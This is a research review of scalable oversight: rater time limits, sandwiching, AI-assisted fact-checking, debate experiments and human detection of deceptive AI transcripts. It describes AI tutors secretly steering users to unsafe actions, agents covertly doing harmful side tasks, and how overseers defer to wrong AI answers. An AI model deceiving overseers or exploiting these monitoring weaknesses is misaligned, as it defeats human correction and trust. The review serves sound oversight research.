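Wen and colleagues chose short time limits because human ratings usually come from individuals with little time, such as anonymous users who spend about a minute. Some evidence suggests that paid raters are hurried too. OSnews quotes a Bloomberg report that Google's contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to check an answer from its Bard chatbot. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, their guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example involved judging advice on doses of a blood-pressure drug.

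The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and the Communications Workers of America helped produce a survey of 160 US data workers. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Unions have an interest in such findings, and the survey covered other work besides rating chatbots, but three minutes is still a realistic limit for some raters.

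A developer can pay evaluators to take more time, though. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 examples. Judging that many would take about 426 hours at three minutes each, or about 4,260 hours at half an hour each, which is enough time to read the passage. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the union survey, the cost would rise from about $6,400 to $64,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, although it may need far more ratings than this study did. A high false approval rate at three minutes is therefore a reason to pay for longer checks before concluding that people cannot do them.

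Changing how the model writes can also help evaluators, even under a strict time limit. In an OpenAI experiment reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school maths problem. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them less accurately. At 250 words a minute, a person reads fewer than 190 words in 45 seconds, so length alone could explain much of the drop in accuracy. Given a few minutes, most of the contractors could presumably have solved the problems themselves.

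Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct solutions that a much smaller model could recognize as correct. After this training, the contractors, again with 45 seconds, judged its solutions about as well as they had judged its solutions from before the training. The model solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

Extra time does not always improve people's judgement if they spend it with an AI. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how long people had and when they could use a language model. More time generally helped them evaluate information. But among those with enough time, people who could use the model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without access. The difference was modest, and the task was not to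 catch a model's errors, but a developer who gives raters more time should check how they use it.

The growing volume of AI work justifies short time limits better than the habits of today's raters do. As AI systems produce more, even a well-paid expert has little time for each part of it, as in the translation of Bun. Three minutes with a long story may be a fair model of that shortage. But the readers in this experiment had only the text, without the AI reviewers and test suite that Sumner had.

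## Non-experts with an AI assistant: sandwiching, its reanalysis and assisted fact-checking

An AI assistant can make up for some of the time or knowledge that a reviewer lacks. When Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model while answering exam questions, or questions about long stories with a five-minute limit, the pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. It is less clear that the people were checking what the model told them, since someone who blindly trusts a good assistant will also score well but will pass on all of its mistakes.

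### How sandwiching works

Bowman and colleagues based their experiment on a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who mark the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed good research, debunked research and a lot of uninformed talk from social media. They may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature.

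The non-experts use a model that knows more than they do, as everyone would if a model knew more than any expert, but here experts can still check their answers. If a method of questioning the model keeps working in such tests, people have some reason to trust that method where no expert can check the answers.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of sandwiching with an early Anthropic assistant. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the published answer keys for MMLU and QuALITY replaced the experts. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited the participants and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

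| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories, five minutes (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best AI configuration alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the AI, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with the AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Excluded participant, alone | 84% | 89% |
| Experts (estimate) or unhurried readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people beat the best AI configuration by about ten points on both tests. They still scored below the experts and the unhurried readers, so both of those groups remained above the AI, as sandwiching requires.

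Ten people took part, five on each test, but the human averages exclude two of them. On each test, one person did far better unaided than the other four, and better than the model. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They excluded both because sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can supply.

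That is a fair reason for this design, but the design limits what we can conclude about people in general. Working alone, the two outliers scored higher than the four-person votes with AI help. Including them would put the unaided averages at about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories, still below the best AI scores. But two people out of ten would be counterexamples to any claim that the model had surpassed unaided human judgment.

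The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, an advantage that no overseer of a more capable model would have. Bowman and colleagues included this feedback so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so the feedback may have made little difference.

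### Answer what you know, defer on the rest

In their notes, the participants described what sounds like careful checking. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text. For the exam questions, they asked for definitions before asking for an answer, or put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing its memory between questions.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants sent the model fewer messages on MMLU questions they got right (4.52 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.60). They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern (3.61 messages against 5.80). If cross-examining the model had been the main source of the gains, one might expect longer conversations to lead to correct answers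 more often.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer without checking it. This strategy can score higher than the model alone. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers, recognizes which ones they know, and accepts the model's answer on the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time, including on the questions this person can't answer, the combined score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 82.5%, which is 7.5 points above the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, the combined score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95, or 96.5%, which is 1.5 points above the model.

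Both scores are higher than the model's own, but this person catches no errors on questions they could not already answer, so their false approval rate on those questions is 100%. Their lead over the model also shrinks from 7.5 points to 1.5 as the model improves, and it disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

The exam results are close to what this strategy would produce. People alone scored 57.2% on four-option questions. If they guessed at random when they did not know the answer, they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% without special prompting. Deferring to it on the remaining 57% would give 75.6%, and the assisted participants scored 75.4%.

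The match is this close partly by luck. Questions that stump people are probably harder for the model too, which would lower the deferring person's score, and people can often rule out an option or two before guessing. Question difficulty could also explain the turn counts, because hard questions lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, however carefully people check. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference probably contributed to the result.

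The votes support the same conclusion, though. On the exam questions, pooling four answers raised accuracy by almost nine points for people working alone but by less than three for people working with the model, as one would expect if the assisted participants had taken their mistakes from the same source. The assisted vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions and was right on 81% of those, so it was fully confident in about 16 of its 22 errors.

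The pattern was reversed on the QuALITY stories. Pooling added about one point when people worked alone and nine when they worked with the model, and conversations that led to correct answers were about as long as those that led to wrong ones (4.53 and 4.54 messages). People who had not read the story could seldom answer from their own knowledge, but they could look up a quotation once the model had pointed to it. With only 100 questions per condition, differences of a few points may be noise. Still, QuALITY offers better evidence than MMLU that participants were checking the model, probably because they had the story to check it against.

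### A model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions that few of them could answer alone. They recruited 192 participants through Prolific and gave each person four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but could not search the web, and they typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

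The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. Anyone who accepted all its answers would score 75%. Before the chat, participants averaged 55%, little better than chance. Afterwards they averaged 69%, significantly below the model. A second group, who first read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers, averaged 73%, not significantly different from 75%.

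Participants would have been at least as accurate if they had accepted all of the model's direct answers. The model's direct answer was wrong on one question for each participant, or 192 times in all, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, which outweighed the 72 corrections.

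In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model gave the right answer during the chat, so the participant may have only agreed with it rather than caught the error. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by approaching the question from several directions. A hospital that worried far more about missed errors than false alarms might prefer these participants to someone who always deferred to the model and scored four points higher.

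Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Showing people arguments for both answers is a minimal form of debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

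The participants in that experiment had little time and could not look anything up. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork and gave each of them 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer written by GPT-4 and were told that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Again, 75% of the answers were correct. The freelancers then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and earned $17.50 per question.

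Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. They got 73% of the questions right and those without the list got 74%, a difference that was not significant. People in both groups spent around 16 hours each on research, and both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer unread.

The research often changed people's minds in the wrong direction. After reading GPT-4's answer and then searching the web, participants grew more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits existing beliefs. Many participants took finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

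That reasoning is partly reasonable, since a person who knows that the AI is usually right and finds nothing against its answer should become somewhat more confident. But these participants were unlikely to recognize a contradiction in surgery or evidence law if they came across one. GPT-4's list gave them little help. For the questions it had answered wrongly, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

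The last 39 freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50, but they still scored only 74% to 75%. They too became more confident in the wrong answers.

Ten other people answered the questions using web search but no AI. They averaged 73%, the same as people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was very small, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. But if they had recruited only the two best searchers, they would have concluded that people without AI easily beat GPT-4.

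The unaided group could also be more useful to an overseer than you would expect from its average accuracy. A person who has seen the AI's answer tends to drift towards it, but someone who hasn't can more easily disagree, which at least shows the overseer which answers to recheck. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, someone who was right 73% of the time on two-option questions would disagree with 73% of the AI's wrong answers. But the same questions will often fool both, so the real figure would be lower.

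*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, states that its null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". The study tested only simple forms of help on questions with two options, and did not test longer debates. Its participants were not specialists, and specialists might have found the same answers much easier to evaluate. GPT-4's suggestions were often poor, so the experiment cannot show what effect good ones would have had.

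### Evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success by changing what the assistant showed people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked Prolific workers to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. They also trained an AI fact-checker to search the web, pick out quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual workers 75.1% and a majority vote of the workers 80.6%.

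Three raters with special training in fact-checking had judged each sentence in this study, and the researchers used their majority answer as the ground truth. The AI thus beat crowdworkers on a test whose correct answers came from trained people. A single trained rater would have been the natural expert baseline, though that rater would not have scored 100%, since the three sometimes disagreed.

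Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should judge. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and handed the sentence to people if at most 62% of the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences selected this way, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' vote 71.3%. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences. The workers had no AI help at this stage, and they did better than the AI only because the researchers sent them the sentences on which it was least confident.

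The researchers then tried nine forms of assistance on the uncertain sentences, with around 70 people per group. Unaided workers averaged 67.3%. The only group that did significantly better saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, and scored 73.3%.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right helps explain why. Showing people the evidence alone raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate where it was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers where it was wrong. They deferred too much to an AI that was wrong on about 40% of the sentences.

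This result makes sense and fits the QuALITY findings, where people did well with quotations they could look up. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The improvement had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine forms of help, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong even if none of them made any difference.

Jain and colleagues tested the evidence-only version again with more people. Combining the workers' votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the study's best result. But that round was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In a third round, unaided workers had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and the evidence no longer helped them significantly. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the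 uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice may account for much of the gain that first seemed to come from the assistant.

Assisted workers never beat the AI across the full set of sentences. They did beat it on the uncertain ones, as did unaided workers, and the combined system beat both the AI and the assisted workers. Higher pay again made little difference. Unaided workers who could double their hourly rate by getting at least 80% of their answers right scored 68.9% on the uncertain sentences, not significantly above the 67.3% without a bonus. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, their accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that was only just significant.

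*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods on a much wider range of tasks, with 416 Prolific workers and newer models. Without help, votes of three workers were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. These scores were similar partly because the researchers had kept only tasks that were difficult for models. But the workers and the model often erred on different questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

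AI assistance removed much of that difference. In one version, workers saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another version, Google's Gemini split each task into smaller parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, which would look like a success on its own, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

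Shi and colleagues warn that they compared separate groups, so they cannot be certain that the assistance caused the drop. They also tried to send each question to whichever of the human or the AI was more likely to be right. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, this left accuracy an average of 0.3 points below that of the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues' method worked because their fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and other developers can't assume the same of their own systems.

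### What an assisted team has to beat

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarize the results, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone. Combining the two lowered performance on decision tasks and raised it on content creation. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, working with a person usually lowered its score. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect either way.

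These averages may depend on whether people could learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the same studies and found that most had not told participants how they had done. Teams tended to do better when they received this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also learned the right answers, and with worse results when they did not. The paper calls the effect of feedback tentative because few experiments had varied it directly. Still, the finding suggests that Bowman and colleagues' participants, who saw every answer, worked under unusually good conditions. An overseer could get some of the same benefit by practicing on older questions whose answers are known.

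An experimenter who reports that AI help improved human oversight should therefore compare the assisted people with the AI alone as well as with unaided people. The AI's own score is what a person would get by accepting every answer. Recchia and colleagues' first group improved from near chance to 69%, a large gain that still left it below the 75% the model scored alone.

Even people who outscore the AI may not have checked its answers, because they can do so by deferring to it only when unsure. To test for this, an experimenter can have people answer each question alone and rate their confidence, then keep their confident answers and replace the rest with the AI's. If people who talk to the AI score no higher than this combination, the conversation has added nothing to their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues could not make this comparison question by question, because their participants answered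 different questions with and without the model. Recchia and colleagues recorded people's confidence before showing them the AI's answer, so their data would allow the comparison.

Even then, accuracy can hide a loss of oversight, as it did for the workers who used Gemini's help. The experimenter therefore also needs to report the false approval rate with and without assistance.

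## Judging arguments: debates before judges who cannot read the source

People who check an AI's answer tend to shift towards agreeing with it, partly because nobody argues the other side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed an oversight method, debate, that adds an opponent. Two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposite answers, and a human judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. One system can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

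Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. Without a debate, a judge with limited computing time can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which mathematicians believe is much larger. The debaters can narrow a long argument to one disputed step, so the judge has to check only that step. In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When competing agents chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. That judge was weak because it could not see most of the image, and most later experiments have similarly weakened human judges by withholding information.

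Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser is therefore wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to defend whatever it says. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the consultancy judge. But a useful assistant is right far more than half the time, so consultancy scores are a poor guide to how accurate people are when they use one.

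### Crowdworkers, student debaters and trained annotators

The main experiments with human judges used questions about the QuALITY stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges see the story, but only for 90 seconds. Experienced writers argued for each answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. The judges, 194 crowdworkers who had passed a short reading test, answered some questions with both sides' quotations and arguments, some with only the quotations, and some with neither. The quotations raised accuracy by several points, but adding the arguments did not raise it further.

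A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers, and the arguments still did not help them.

Michael and colleagues let judges see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. The 19 participants, who served as both judges and debaters, were 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and had no fixed time limit, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges learned the right answer after every debate. The average debate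 between people revealed only 3.5% of the story.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges through the annotation company Pareto, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. The judges read transcripts of up to 900 words, with genuine quotations marked. Over the whole project, they spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each.

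| Judges | Access to the story | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 screened crowdworkers | Full story, 90 seconds | 72–74%, with quotations | Not tested | 68–72% |
| 16 selected freelancers | Full story, 5 minutes | 74.8%, with quotations | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Student debaters and researchers, with human debaters | Quotations only | About 50% (estimate) | 74% | 84% |
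| The same pool, with AI debaters | Quotations only | About 50% (estimate) | 80% | 78% |
| 21 trained annotators, with AI debaters | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The ranges for the crowdworkers reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer. The freelancers could abstain, and did so about 7% to 8% of the time. Michael and colleagues did not test judges alone, but in 91% of debates the judges started with odds between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues measured their 60% on a separate set of questions.

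The ten-point lead in accuracy for debates between people was only just significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also began the consultancies about four months after the debates, by which time the mix of participants had changed. But accuracy probably understates how badly judges did in the consultancies. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued. Someone who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1, while someone 95% sure of the wrong answer would score below −4. Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, which is worse than if they had all said 50% and stopped at once. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

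### How much of the gain comes from the quotations

The experiments in the table differ in too many other ways to show that better judges made debate work. The debaters were different people or models, and their skill matters. When Khan and colleagues used weaker AI debaters, human judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues also found that judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript, so the chance to ask questions probably explains little of the improvement since 2022. Time is another possible explanation, though Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference between 60 seconds and 120 in a pilot.

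The comparison conditions differ too. Both 2022 experiments included a condition in which judges saw the two sides' quotations but not their arguments, which showed what the arguments added. In the experiments where judges could not read the story, they got quotations and arguments together, so any benefit of the quotations counted as a benefit of debate. Khan and colleagues tested the two separately only with an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also did best with evidence alone. A person shown only both sides' best quotations might therefore do as well as a debate judge, but neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested this.

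Some of the gain may also come from hearing both sides, even if they don't answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge read arguments from two separate consultants, one for each answer. On the easier questions, the judge was right 82.2% of the time with two consultants, 82.5% after a debate and 73.5% with one consultant. On the harder questions, the figures were 62.0%, 65.7% and 56.7% respectively, so the exchange itself added 3.7 points.

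### AI models in the judge's seat

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models weaker than the debaters as judges. This let them add mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images to the reading task. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Judges who answer the question themselves are harder to beat. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Kenton and colleagues found little benefit over direct answering when the judge had all the information. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

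The substitution assumes that a weak model misjudges a strong one the way a person would misjudge an AI beyond human ability. There are reasons to doubt this. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favored longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped. The AI judges were also overconfident and less accurate than people judging the same debates, who were underconfident.

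Carro and colleagues showed debates by Claude Opus 4.5 to people and to several AI models. People became more accurate, as did GPT-5.2 (from 84.8% to 90.4%). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A researcher who used only one of these models as a stand-in for people could have concluded that debate helps judges, has no effect or makes them much less accurate, depending on the model.

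### Missing information and missing ability

A judge who has not read the story lacks information, whereas an overseer of a much more capable AI may have all the information and still be unable to follow it. Researchers withhold the story anyway because they can still score the judge's verdict. The stories are obscure fiction, so judges can't know the answer from elsewhere and have to rely on the debaters. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who knew as much as the debaters could ignore them and answer alone. Withholding the story also lets researchers use capable judges, so a failure is less likely to result from careless reading.

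A single quotation can give a judge the information they lack. Suppose the honest debater finds decisive evidence in 80% of debates, and the judge recognizes it 95% of the time and otherwise guesses between the two answers. The judge recognizes the evidence in 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, of debates and guesses correctly in half of the other 24%, for a total of 88%. Now suppose the evidence is a faulty step in a proof, which the debater still finds 80% of the time but the judge recognizes only 30% of the time. Then the judge's accuracy falls to 62%. Experiments with withheld stories mostly test whether debaters find the evidence, because almost anyone can understand a sentence from a science-fiction story once they see it.

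The judges' mistakes fit this explanation, because the judges seldom reached the limit of what they could understand. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them, while the judge had made an invalid leap of logic in only 2%. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

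The few tests of less capable judges are less encouraging, though the judges were AI models. Before settling on withheld stories, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate exam questions in front of Claude 2, a less capable model that saw the same questions. The debates did not improve Claude 2's answers. Khan and colleagues suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments, the weakness that matters for oversight. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that it brought no benefit on code and logic tasks when the critic lacked that advantage.

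The withheld story is still a good model of the problem faced by Sumner, who could understand any given line of the translated Bun code but had no time to read a million of them. An overseer in that position needs someone to point out the relevant lines, and these experiments suggest that two opposed AI systems could do it. The experiments give much less reason to expect that debate would help someone who cannot understand the lines at all. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that skilled debaters might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and they hope that judges would then at least report that they are unsure.

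### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers often have a prior view of the answer, unlike readers of an unseen story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people on Prolific and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could question the AI advisers, which had relevant sources to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

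Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Its lead over consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 points among skeptics, and the smaller lead was not significant. The leads differed because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% and raised the skeptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Skeptics had also started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views were a poor guide to how well they would judge a particular claim.

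Rahman and colleagues also report enough detail to calculate a false approval rate. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it in 144 of 230 sessions, or 63%. In debates, they accepted the wrong answer 30% of the time. When the consultant was right, judges agreed 84% of the time. If judges responded the same way to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy would be 79%, nine points higher than in debates, but they would still accept 63% of the adviser's mistakes. An overseer who mainly needs to catch errors should therefore prefer debate even where it lowers overall accuracy.

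Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific and asked them about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computers. They kept 507 after excluding some, including those who failed an attention check. They withheld no text, and the debaters' claims were not verified. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The debate group started unusually low, which may exaggerate the gain. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. When these groups are included, accuracy among all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%.

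That is far below the 88% that trained annotators reached with verified quotations. The questions were different, but Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true.

Prior belief mattered more in this experiment. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who began with the correct general belief about a topic. Among those with the wrong belief, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, a larger gain, but still below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had written the false statements to follow from the false belief. For instance, someone who thinks nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The COVID-19 claims had no such built-in link to the judges' views.

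Letting judges see everything about the question did not by itself make the experiment a test of ability. Someone who did not know about the ban lacked a fact that they could have found in a minute with a search engine, had the instructions allowed it. Carro and colleagues nevertheless regard their participants as less capable than the debaters, not merely less informed.

Pooling judges' verdicts helped in both settings. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and the confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

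None of these studies showed the same debates to experts and non-experts, so the effect of expertise remains unknown. Judges did vary greatly in accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. Nobody knows whether such judges would keep their lead on material they could read in full but not understand. Researchers could test this by showing novices and specialists the same debates about a proof or a program, and letting both groups read the entire proof or program.

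## Detecting deception: single crowdworkers, majority votes and assisted crowdworkers

Someone reading the record of an AI assistant's work usually has no opposing debater to expose lies and must decide alone whether the assistant was honest. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave this task to crowdworkers and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On one of their three deception tests, GPT-5-mini did better than the average crowdworker but worse than a majority vote of three crowdworkers.

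### Three kinds of dishonest assistant

The questions came from nine datasets, six of them on knowledge, reasoning and reading. The other three contain transcripts, and participants said whether the assistant's behavior in each one was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor chats with a user while secretly trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant discusses a factual question and either answers honestly or defends a wrong answer. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does a routine job, such as organizing emails, and may also secretly do something harmful.

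Xu and colleagues recruited 424 people from a Prolific pool with experience in evaluating AI models, paid them £15 an hour and kept the 420 who passed the attention checks. On average, participants answered 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each, although the interface showed a warning only after ten minutes. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the "unassisted" group may have had some help.

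The researchers also removed the AI systems' private reasoning, because it made deception too easy for both people and AI to detect. An overseer who can read a model's reasoning would therefore have an easier job than these participants.

### One person, three people and twenty samples

Shi and colleagues later ran similar tests with people from the same Prolific pool, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They reused SHADE-Arena and added Liar's Bench, where the task is to judge whether an AI assistant's final message is deceptive.

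| Test | One person | Vote of three people | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (Xu and colleagues) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies (Xu and colleagues) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (Xu and colleagues) | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| SHADE-Arena (Shi and colleagues) | 56.0% | 61.0% | Sonnet 68.9%, Gemini 71.7% |
| Liar's Bench (Shi and colleagues) | 45.8% | 46.9% | Sonnet 46.6%, Gemini 42.6% |

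On Hidden Agenda, GPT-5-mini scored four points higher than the average crowdworker and less than two points lower than the majority vote. The test had only 60 items, of which the majority vote got 50 right and GPT-5-mini got 49, so one different answer would have produced a tie. GPT-5-mini's lead over individual crowdworkers is not much more certain, since the margin of error on 60 items is about ten points either way. The results were similar on Liar's Bench, where Sonnet scored slightly higher than individual crowdworkers and the majority vote got one more of the 371 items right than Sonnet did.

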